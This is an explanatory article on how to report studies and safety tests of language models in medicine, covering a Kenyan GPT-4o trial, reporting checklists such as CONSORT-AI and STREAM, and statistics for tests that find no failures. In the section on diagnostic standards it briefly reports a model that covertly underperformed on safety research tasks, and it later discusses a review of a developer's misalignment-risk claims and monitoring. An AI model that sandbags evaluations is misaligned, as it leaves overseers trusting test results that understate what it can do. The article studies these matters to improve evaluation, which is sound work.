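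*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a model with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The trial included 103 of them, all using the same electronic record. For 52 officers, GPT-4o read the notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The other 51 worked without it. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the model with one patient would find it hard to ignore with the next.

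This choice makes each officer's patients a cluster, like several questions about one patient story. Agweyu and colleagues planned for clustering to multiply the variance by 1.5, so 9,000 patients would give about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones. With about 90 patients per officer, a correlation of only 0.006 between patients of the same officer is enough to produce this effect.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show a benefit.

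The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted ratio favours the model. The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the officer, and the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without, while another had 90 with and 585 without. If patients at some clinics are more likely to have a treatment failure, the raw totals are misleading. The CONSORT checklist includes both the numbers in each group and the estimated effect, so readers can notice such a reversal and look for the reason.

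The trial was large, but it was designed to detect only a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The officers' notes gave a more favorable result, which would have looked like a clear success if the trial had measured nothing else. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing.

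### How rare these trials are

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19, or 0.4% of the total, were prospective randomised trials with real patient data.

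The 19 would not include trials with invented scenarios, such as Bean and colleagues', so the total number of randomised trials is higher. The October 2026 review of reporting gaps covered 74 trial reports. More have come out this year, including *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Researchers have still tested most medical uses of these models only on questions and simulations.

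Some simulations are much more demanding than an exam. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published that month in *Science*. In the study, Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

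Unlike the models in Bean and colleagues' test without users, MAI-DxO had to gather the information itself. The MAI-DxO study is therefore good evidence that the system can diagnose better than generalists under those conditions. It doesn't measure how well physicians would do using MAI-DxO, or whether patients would be healthier. Real patients may also forget to mention a drug or misunderstand a question, which doesn't happen in simulated cases. For reporting purposes, the study is closer to a test of diagnostic accuracy than to a trial of a treatment, and the 83% is not a forecast of results in a clinic.

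### What the guidelines for trials require

CONSORT 2025 has 30 items, and most apply unchanged to a trial of a chatbot. Hopewell and colleagues explain that the new version added an item (24a) on how the treatment was actually delivered, such as whether participants adhered to it. This item is especially useful in chatbot trials, because a person assigned to use the chatbot may never open it.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomized trials. The main additions cover the version of the AI system, the data it receives, the skills its users need, its output, how that output affected decisions, and its errors. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, had few published trials to work from. They searched a trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 registered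 trials of AI, seven of which had published results.

Several of these items suit systems that read scans better than chatbots that answer patients. Authors have to state the minimum quality of the input data and how they handled poor data, such as a blurred scan. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a vague or incomplete message. Excluding blurred scans may be reasonable if a clinic can repeat them, but a trial that excluded people who write vague messages would leave out the users who had trouble in Bean and colleagues' study. Authors should instead report how often messages lacked important information and whether the chatbot asked for it.

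SPIRIT-AI, the counterpart to CONSORT-AI for trial protocols, adds 15 items. Most match those in CONSORT-AI, but *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* also calls for a description of existing evidence about the system, including whether that evidence came from a similar use and population. A protocol for a MediChat trial would have to state that the 70% came from 50 questions that researchers typed in.

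Both AI extensions supplement guidelines that have since changed. CONSORT-AI uses the item numbers of CONSORT 2010, which Hopewell and colleagues say nobody should use any more. Its items on the treatment fall under the old item 5, now item 13, and its item on errors falls under the old item 19, now item 27. SPIRIT-AI extends the 2013 checklist, which *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) replaced. Hopewell and colleagues recommend using the existing extensions until their developers align them with the new guidelines, so authors have to match the old item numbers to the new ones themselves.

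DECIDE-AI, the guideline for small early studies in real clinical settings, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It treats the users of a system as study participants alongside the patients, so it covers users in more detail than CONSORT-AI does, as the table shows. "Partly" and "absent" mean the same as in the earlier tables.

| | CONSORT 2025 | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
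| Model version | Partly (13) | Asked for (5i) | Asked for (4a) |
| Changes to the model during the study | Partly (10) | Partly (5i) | Asked for (11) |
| What users typed | Absent | Partly (5ii) | Partly (4b) |
| Training for users | Partly (13) | Partly (5iv) | Asked for (3c) |
| How often people used the model | Partly (24a) | Absent | Asked for (10a) |
| Whether they followed its advice | Partly (24a) | Partly (5vi) | Asked for (12) |
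| The model's errors | Partly (27) | Asked for (19) | Asked for (13a) |
| Who judged the outcomes | Partly (20a) | Absent | Absent |

No extension of CONSORT or CHART for trials of language models appears to have come out by early December 2026. In September, Gringras and Salahshoor still listed only CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI for trials. Until an extension comes out, researchers reporting a full trial can borrow DECIDE-AI's items on user training, use of the system, changes to it and users' agreement with it (3c, 10a, 11 and 12), although its developers wrote them for earlier-stage studies.

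Reports of AI trials already include most of what CONSORT-AI requires. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after the guideline and found a median concordance of 90%, although researchers said they had used the guideline in only ten. But the algorithm's version was among the items most often left out, so a report can score 90% without identifying which version the researchers tested.

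### A model that changes during the trial

A trial can last for months, and the company that makes the model may update it during that time. CONSORT-AI's item 5(i) only requires researchers to report which version they used, but Liu and colleagues' explanation adds that they should also report whether the version changed during the trial, what was different and why. CONSORT-AI doesn't cover systems that keep learning from new data, because Liu and colleagues knew of none in healthcare. A commercial chatbot may not learn continuously, but an unannounced update affects participants in much the same way.

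DECIDE-AI's item 11 is more useful because it also requires authors to report when each change happened and how the outcomes changed afterwards. Suppose researchers randomise 400 people on warfarin to use either MediChat or their usual sources, and record whether they choose a safe painkiller. If ExampleCorp updates the model halfway through, item 11 would require the researchers to report when the update happened and how participants' choices changed afterwards.

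| | With MediChat | Without MediChat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 10 points |
| After the update | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 points |
| Whole trial | 130 of 200 (65%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 5 points |

The comparison in each period is fair because the researchers kept assigning people to both groups at random. But the 5-point difference is an average across two versions of MediChat, and only the updated one is still available. The update may not have made MediChat worse, since the 95% intervals for the difference overlap, at about −3 to 23 points before the update and −14 to 14 after it. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would take about 1,470 people in each group, so few trials will measure the effect of an update. Researchers can still report the date of the update and the results for each period, so that others can pool the results.

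Researchers can usually keep the model from changing during a trial by using a dated snapshot through an API, but the protocol should state what they will do if the company withdraws the snapshot before the trial ends.

Even experienced teams can leave the model version unclear. Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston helped to write CONSORT-AI and also co-authored the Kenyan trial, which followed that guideline. The article gives the temperature and other settings but identifies the model as GPT-4o, "May 2025 release", although enrolment began on 22 April 2025. It does not explain the discrepancy. The date may be an error for May 2024, when OpenAI released an earlier snapshot, or the model may have changed in the first weeks of the trial.

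### Conversations that differ for every participant

When researchers write the questions, they can publish every prompt and answer, as CHART requires. In a trial, participants write the prompts, and their conversations may include names, diagnoses and other private details. Authors can still report the system prompt, if they know it, and the instructions participants saw. They should also report how many people used the chatbot, how often, and how many messages they sent.

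Publishing the conversations takes more planning, because researchers need participants' consent and have to remove identifying details. The Kenyan team cannot publish the full medical records, but it plans to release de-identified text of what the officers typed and what the model replied in the 2,000 consultations that the panel reviewed. CONSORT's item on data sharing (4) does not mention transcripts, though authors could read "any other materials" as including them.

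Readers also need a summary, because few will read thousands of transcripts. For their 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues recorded whether the first message contained enough information, whether the user supplied it later, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the user followed them. Other trials could use the same four questions to distinguish bad advice from good advice that people ignore. But 30 conversations are too few for precise figures. The first message was incomplete in 16 of them, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 36% to 70%.

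Researchers should let participants write prompts in their own words. If they give participants a tested prompt to paste in, the prompt becomes part of the treatment, and the report should describe it.

### Training, and what the control group uses

A short lesson in using the model could change the result of a trial. If the researchers tell people to list all their medicines before using MediChat, fewer will forget to mention warfarin. CONSORT-AI asks what level of expertise users needed, and mentions training only in its explanation. DECIDE-AI requires authors to describe the training (3c) and to report how users improved with practice, or say that they did not study this (14b). Authors should report the length and content of the training, since a clinic that skips it may not get the same result.

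Participants' earlier experience with AI tools also matters. Bean and colleagues surveyed participants about their use of language models before the trial. In Kenya, the same network of clinics had already studied an almost identical tool in about 40,000 consultations. Some officers in the control group may have learned from it, which would have made the two groups more alike.

The control group may also use AI during the trial. Participants assigned to their "usual sources" in 2026 may well ask another chatbot or read an AI-generated answer at the top of a search page. The trial then compares MediChat with other AI products, so finding no difference would not mean that chatbots are useless. CONSORT item 24b covers other care that participants received, but researchers might not think of a chatbot as care. Researchers should ask control participants what they used and report the numbers.

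In Bean and colleagues' trial, the team replaced 98 participants after the models failed to respond to them in time. This is reasonable if the fault lay in the research platform and the aim was to study conversations. But if patients would meet the same failures in the real product, excluding the affected participants makes the product look better than it is. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the treatment.

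Authors should define the intention-to-treat analysis precisely. Agweyu and colleagues say in their methods that patients seen by an officer from the wrong group stayed in this analysis, but they report in their results that the primary analysis left out 254 consultations because of possible mix-ups between the groups. The number is small and similar in both groups (130 and 124), but the trial had 196 treatment failures, so these exclusions could affect the result.

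### Outcomes that someone has to judge

Deaths and hospital admissions need little interpretation, but they are rare in primary care. The Kenyan trial recorded six deaths and 27 admissions among more than 9,000 patients, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on such events would require more than 100,000 patients. Most trials will therefore depend on outcomes that someone has to judge, such as whether a diagnosis was right or a treatment failed.

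In the Kenyan trial, two doctors independently reviewed each possible treatment failure without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled the cases they could not agree on. CONSORT requires authors to report whether outcome assessors were blinded (20a). Blinding is easier here than when grading a chatbot's answers, because the doctors can judge what happened to the patient without seeing the model's text. None of the three guidelines in the table has an item on agreement between assessors, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report how often the doctors agreed.

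Blinded assessors' mistakes should not favour either group, but they can make a real benefit look smaller. Suppose a model halves the rate of treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The assessors recognise every failure but also wrongly record a failure in 1% of the other patients. They will then report failure rates of about 3% without the model and 2% with it, so the halving will look like a reduction of a third.

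Researchers can also use programs to score outcomes. Bean and colleagues used one to match participants' answers with the doctors' lists of conditions, allowing for spelling mistakes, and checked it against 200 answers they had scored by hand. They also used GPT-4o to extract the conditions mentioned in each conversation. They published the prompt, but they describe no similar check of its output in their methods section. Trial authors who use a model in this way should report it as fully as any other model grader.

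The model's own errors need a separate analysis. Item 19 of CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to include one or explain its absence, but does not specify which errors to look for. In Kenya, the panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. It judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these consultations and partly in another 57%, which may help explain why the model made so little difference to patients.

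Assessors who review only a sample of red alerts can find bad advice, but not cases in which the model showed green when it should have raised an alarm. To find those, they would also have to review a random sample of consultations with a green signal. For MediChat, the researchers should likewise read conversations that seemed to go well, including those in which nobody mentioned warfarin.

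## Reporting developers' capability and safety tests

AI developers usually report their pre-release tests themselves, in model reports or system cards released with the model. Some tests measure capabilities, such as whether the model can solve laboratory problems as well as an expert, and others measure behaviour, such as how often it gives dangerous advice. A trial of MediChat would have patients, an ethics committee and probably a journal whose editors could insist on a checklist, but ExampleCorp may have none of these when it tests a new version before release.

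The company that runs the tests usually also sells the model, so it has an interest in the result. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, compares this with drug development, where similar incentives often led companies to bury evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects.

### Which medical habits transfer

Medical researchers register their plans before they collect data, which is the main safeguard against unreported results. Registration may be even more important for AI tests, because trying another prompt or setting can take minutes, and a team could run dozens of configurations and publish the one it likes best. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that peer reviewers ask whether authors shared the model and prompt specifications in advance and how many configurations they tested.

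AI researchers can register a test before the model exists. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data sets, the configurations, the rules for excluding answers and the thresholds for judging the results. They then ran the same tests on six models that came out later, so nobody could have chosen the settings to suit those models. A developer could similarly register its tests before it finishes training a model.

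Developers should also state in advance which score would change their decision, for example by delaying a release. Suppose ExampleCorp decides that a score below 60% on a 50-question test means its model lacks an expert skill. The model gets 28 questions right, or 56%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 69%. ExampleCorp therefore has to say whether the threshold applies to the score or to the top of the interval. If it applies to the top of the interval, the model would count as lacking the skill only if it got 23 or fewer questions right.

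A comparator helps readers interpret a score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models on six chemistry and biology tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers of the original report could not have known this. At least one of these comparisons gave Gemini an advantage, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

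CONSORT's flow diagram accounts for every participant from enrolment to analysis, and a report on an AI test can account for every run in the same way. If ExampleCorp starts 60 runs, loses 10 to software errors and grades the other 50, readers need all three numbers. A model that does something unexpected may be more likely to crash the test, so the lost runs could include ones in which the model failed.

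Other medical practices fit AI evaluations poorly. A doctor needs to know how common a disease is to interpret a positive test. In the speed-bump study, 34 of 64 patients had appendicitis, and 61% of the positive results were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 7% would be correct in a group where 5% had appendicitis. ExampleCorp is testing one model, which either has the skill or lacks it, so this calculation has no prevalence to use.

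STARD's items on recruiting patients also assume that a sample should resemble the people who will take the test. Safety testers often look for the worst cases by writing prompts meant to cause failures, and the failure rate on those prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Diagnostic standards also assume that whatever is being tested does not react to the test's purpose, but OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research.

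### What a model report should contain

STREAM, written for model reports, is the closest equivalent to a medical reporting guideline (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test for chemical and biological knowledge that people could misuse. Three lead authors wrote separate drafts, combined them, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They do not mention a Delphi survey.

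STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- *Relevance*: the capability and the risk that each test concerns, the scores that would show the capability to be present or absent, and an example question
- *Test and grading*: the number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and the grading process
- *Elicitation*: the model version, the safeguards active during the test, and what the testers did to bring out the model's best performance
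- *Performance*: typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- *Baseline*: how people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison
- *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements, and how long the team had to consider the results before release

A model report receives a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. As with CONSORT, a report can meet every criterion even if the tests it describes are badly flawed.

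STREAM covers model graders better than the medical checklists do. For full credit, developers must name the grading model and any changes to it, share an example of the grading prompt, and say whether they combined several grades for each answer. They must also say whether they compared the grader with people or another grader and, if so, how closely the two agreed. STREAM doesn't require a two-by-two table of the grader's errors, so readers still may not be able to correct the score for those errors.

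Under STREAM, developers either report results for major variations in test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that they tested none. The medical checklists have no comparable item for prompt wording. STREAM's requirements for describing prompts are looser. A brief description earns partial credit, and full credit requires examples only "if possible". Developers must give the number of questions, but they don't have to explain why that number was enough.

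Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 at least partly, and at least one met eight fully. Individual tests met fewer. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No report gave an example question or full details of elicitation, or described concrete results that would have changed its conclusion.

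One of their cases shows how much a test's format can matter. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option per question. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later required them to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was hardly a reporting failure. But a reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

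The three people who wrote this comparison also helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The model reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what the reports lacked in spring 2025 but can't show whether the standard improves reporting.

### Planning the test in advance

A developer can complete STREAM after the tests are over. PREP-Eval starts before testing and divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains any departures from the plan. If the plan contains sensitive details, they can register it privately, for example with a review board.

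The table compares the two, with the same labels as the earlier tables of checklists.

| | STREAM | PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made before the test | Partly (1ii, 6ii) | Asked for (3.2, 6.4) |
| Prompts | Partly (3iii) | Partly (6.4) |
| Number of questions | Asked for (2i) | Partly (1.3) |
| Repeated runs | Asked for (4ii) | Partly (1.2) |
| Human graders | Asked for (2iv) | Asked for (4.1, 4.3) |
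| Model graders | Asked for (2v) | Partly (1.3, 4.1) |

PREP-Eval is vaguer because it has to fit any kind of AI system. It tells evaluators to check that their data set is large and diverse enough, without requiring a calculation. It mentions variation across repeated trials only as an example of something evaluators could set a limit for, and prompts only as an example of what belongs in an appendix. For human graders, it calls for written criteria, training or instructions, and a measure of agreement.

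There is little evidence that evaluators have used the protocol. Carro and colleagues apply it to six cases, but five are existing studies that they fitted to it afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. The project's page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists the paper as under review and a collection of sample evaluations as planned.

One of the cases shows why registration matters. A team set out to find prompts that made GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. In samples of 100, ordinary prompts did so about 30% of the time and the team's prompts did so 74% of the time. Carro and colleagues give the target as more than 70%, but the team had not publicly registered its plan, so readers can't check that it chose the target before seeing the result. The 95% interval for 74 out of 100 is about 65% to 82%, which includes values below the target. The true uncertainty is larger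 because many of the prompts were about the same few political subjects.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that PREP-Eval doesn't suit purely exploratory work or tests on very short deadlines. Developers often evaluate new models under intense time pressure, so this excludes some of the tests that need it most. A company could still write the plan once and reuse it for each release, changing only what is new.

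### A public record of test results

Developers and outside evaluators publish scores in many places and formats. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a public tool that gathers these scores and shows what information is missing. They based its reporting framework on a review of 52 papers and refined the tool after interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The framework covers a test from its design through its publication and later use.

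For each result, Evaluation Cards show whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and whether the developer or someone else reported the score. They also rate how complete the benchmark's documentation is and flag scores that may not be comparable, but they set no pass mark. The records have fields for the prompt template, temperature, answer length and reasoning settings. Researchers can also see how the testers configured a model grader, while a simpler view explains the main gaps in plain language.

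Reuel and colleagues applied the tool to more than 100,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the limit on answer length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both developers and outsiders had reported results, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of all pairs.

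These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. The tool reads databases and leaderboards, so a temperature setting that appears only in a model report may count as missing. No record linked to a registered plan, but the field for that link is part of the new format, and few people have had time to use it.

The comparability flag uses the same 5% threshold for every test and ignores sampling variability. In the earlier example of repeated runs, two runs of MediChat would differ by more than 5 percentage points about 31% of the time, even with the same model, prompt and settings. A flag is therefore a reason to look for differences in the setup, but it can't establish that there are any.

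### Government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for automated benchmarks. It published a draft in January 2026. It took comments until March 31, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

In the first of the draft's three stages, evaluators define clear objectives (Practice 1.1) and then choose benchmarks that meet them (Practice 1.2). This order guards against the common shortcut of running a popular benchmark and deciding afterwards what it measured.

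The draft concentrates on capabilities. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers, argues that accuracy alone is too narrow a goal and that NIST should treat reliability as equally important. A model that always gets the same 70% of questions right has the same accuracy as one that gets every question right 70% of the time. A hospital could learn which subjects to avoid with the first model, but it could never rely on a single answer from the second.

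A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, covers uncertainty in benchmark scores. It uses generalised linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate differences between questions and between models at the same time. NIST tried this method on results from 22 models on three benchmarks and found that the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international government network, refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail on testing AI agents. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is the hardest part when a test finds nothing wrong.

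### When a test finds no failures

Suppose ExampleCorp tests MediChat 4 in 50 independent conversations about dangerous drug combinations, and the graders find no dangerous advice. The observed failure rate is 0%, but the true rate may be higher. If it is *p*, the chance of 50 conversations without a failure is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. The result therefore rules out rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence (a one-sided bound), but not a rate of 3% or 5%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound, in this case 6%. To lower the bound to 1%, ExampleCorp would need 299 trials without a failure, and for 0.1% it would need 2,995.

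Rare failures matter when a product has many users. If MediChat 4 gave dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 such conversations, it would do so about 100 times in a million, but 50 trials would have only a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem.

The bound of 5.8% also assumes that the trials are independent and that the graders miss no dangerous answers. If ExampleCorp had tested ten drug combinations five times each, and the five answers about each combination were always alike, it would effectively have only ten independent trials and a bound of 26%. If the graders recognised only 80% of dangerous answers, the bound for 50 independent trials would rise from 5.8% to 7.3%.

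However many trials there are, the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Fifty short conversations in English provide little evidence about long ones, or about patients who write in another language. A careful model report might put the result like this:

> We found no dangerous advice in 50 independent conversations, each about a different drug combination (one-sided 95% upper bound 5.8%). All were in English and had no more than four messages. We used the release version of MediChat 4 with its normal safeguards and did not test attempts to get around them.

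### Abilities that a test can miss

A failure rate describes what a model does under certain conditions, but a developer may want to know what it could do if someone tried hard. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's best performance, which can include better prompts, access to tools, more computing time and repeated attempts. If the elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the test setup more than the model. For example, MedGemma's written answers scored lower than the options to which it assigned the highest probability.

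If a model solves a difficult task in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. If that person can recognise the right answer, the average score understates what they can achieve with the model. The report should therefore give the number of attempts and the best result as well as the average.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. When SecureBio evaluated a model before its release, it compared the model with two others that refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some test sets, and it corrected the scores for refusals. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its score is 30% if refusals count as errors and 75% if they are excluded. The first figure describes what an ordinary user would get. The second may be closer to what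 someone could get by bypassing the safeguards, although the model may have answered only the easier questions.

Doctors can use a negative test to help rule out a disease because they know how often the test misses it. The speed-bump question missed one of 34 patients with appendicitis, which the researchers knew from histology. Developers rarely have an equivalent way to confirm what a model can do, so they can't measure how often a test misses an ability. They could at least run the same setup on a model already known to have the ability. If that model also fails, the test is too weak to rule out the ability in other models.

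STREAM includes an unusual item in which developers state how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and what that would mean for the risk. These forecasts will often be wrong, but they discourage readers from treating a low score as permanent.

### Withheld details and outside reviewers

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A test question about a dangerous capability may contain dangerous information, and a description of how testers got past the safeguards could help others do the same. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

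McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the model report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that reviewer. The information then counts as reported under STREAM. Developers can also publish an example question with the sensitive parts removed. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test.

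Developers can't justify most of the gaps in their model reports by a need for secrecy, because publishing the number of questions, the number of runs, the confidence intervals and the agreement between graders will rarely help anyone misuse a model.

Private review also has limits, because readers have to trust that the reviewer was competent and independent, had enough time, and saw everything relevant. A statement that "an outside expert reviewed our tests" doesn't help readers if the expert saw only a summary.

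A recent case shows how much private evidence can matter. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

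That reason might not apply to a more capable MediChat 5. Someone who read only the public report could agree with the overall conclusion and still trust the monitoring too much.

When reviewers publish their verdict, they should therefore also state what kinds of evidence they saw, what the company declined to show them, and whether the private material made them more or less confident. They can do this without revealing any test questions.

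## Judging a finished report

METR saw private evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but a journal reviewer of the MediChat study will usually have only the manuscript, its supplements and perhaps a completed checklist. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* advises authors to enter the page where they report each subitem. The page numbers help a reviewer find the information, but not judge whether the study was done well.

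### A reading order

A reviewer should start with the claim, because it determines how strong the evidence has to be. If the grading was fair, 35 acceptable answers out of 50 are enough to support "MediChat answered most of these questions acceptably", but far from enough to support "MediChat is safe for patients". The table lists the remaining checks in order, with the CHART items under which authors should have reported the information.

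| Question for the reviewer | CHART items | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors claim? | 2b, 11a, 11c | "Safe" or "accurate", with no version, users or outcome named |
| What did they run? | 3a, 6a, 6b | A product name without a date |
| On which questions? | 5a, 5b | Questions that the authors reworded after seeing answers |
| How often? | 8, 9a | One run of each question |
| Who graded the answers? | 7a, 7b | One grader who knew the source |
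| How uncertain is the result? | 10a | A percentage without a confidence interval |

Checking the design before the grading can save time. If the authors make a claim about a website but tested the model through an API, the reviewer can object before checking any grades. If the design seems to match the claim, a few accepted and rejected answers in the supplement are worth reading, since they may show more about the grading than the authors' description does.

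The abstract is a poor substitute for the full report. CHART's separate checklist for abstracts covers who wrote the prompts but not whether any answers were harmful. An author can follow it and still omit a dangerous answer from the abstract, which is the only part many doctors read.

### What audits of published studies find

Reviewers will often find that the information is missing. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, checked 159 studies against the 2024 version of MI-CLEAR-LLM. The studies were published between November 2022 and June 2024 in journals in the top tenth of their specialty by impact factor. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, similarly audited 246 radiology studies published by the end of 2024.

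| Information reported | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 100% | 100% |
| Version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of the test | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Handling of randomness | 15.1% | 22.8% |

The two figures for version reporting probably differ so much because the audits counted different things. Ko and colleagues recorded whether a study gave a version, while Suh and colleagues required the exact one. "GPT-4" might pass the first test, but it doesn't identify a snapshot. A reader who saw only the 96.9% could wrongly conclude that authors already report versions adequately.

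The 49.1% figure for prompts includes any study that gave details of at least one element of the exact wording, such as spelling or punctuation, so fewer may have printed every prompt. Suh and colleagues counted full prompts separately and found that 41.1% of studies provided them, 32.9% gave only examples or parts, and 26.0% gave none.

The 15.1% comes from an earlier paper on the same 159 studies and is the share with clear documentation of how researchers dealt with randomness. In 134 of the studies, the researchers did not report how many times they ran each query, and in only 20 did they analyse how consistent repeated answers were. The 22.8% in the radiology audit is the share of studies that gave the number of runs, which is a less demanding standard.

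Only 13.2% of the studies in Ko and colleagues' audit made clear whether any test data was used to train the model or tune the prompt, and 6.3% mentioned whether the model could search the web. The median study satisfied six of the 14 components the team checked, and the best two satisfied 11. In the radiology audit, only 20 of the 47 studies that compared a model with human readers mentioned whether the readers were blinded.

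Reviews of single specialties describe similar problems. In *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, Unger, Soffer and colleagues (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that authors often left out details of their prompts and data and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covers eight studies of cancer chatbots, only two of which reported model parameters such as temperature.

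### Whether the checklists have helped

Most of these audits measure how authors reported their work before they had a suitable checklist. MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared online in September 2024, after every study in Ko and colleagues' sample had been published. CHART came out in August 2025, which was also too late for the radiology studies to use.

Suh and colleagues compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when the preprint of TRIPOD-LLM appeared. Reporting did not improve, and the share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. TRIPOD-LLM is very unlikely to have caused the fall. The comparison can't show that the guideline failed either, because papers published in autumn 2024 had probably been submitted before July, and the audit ended only five months after the preprint. Measuring an effect would require studies from 2025 and 2026.

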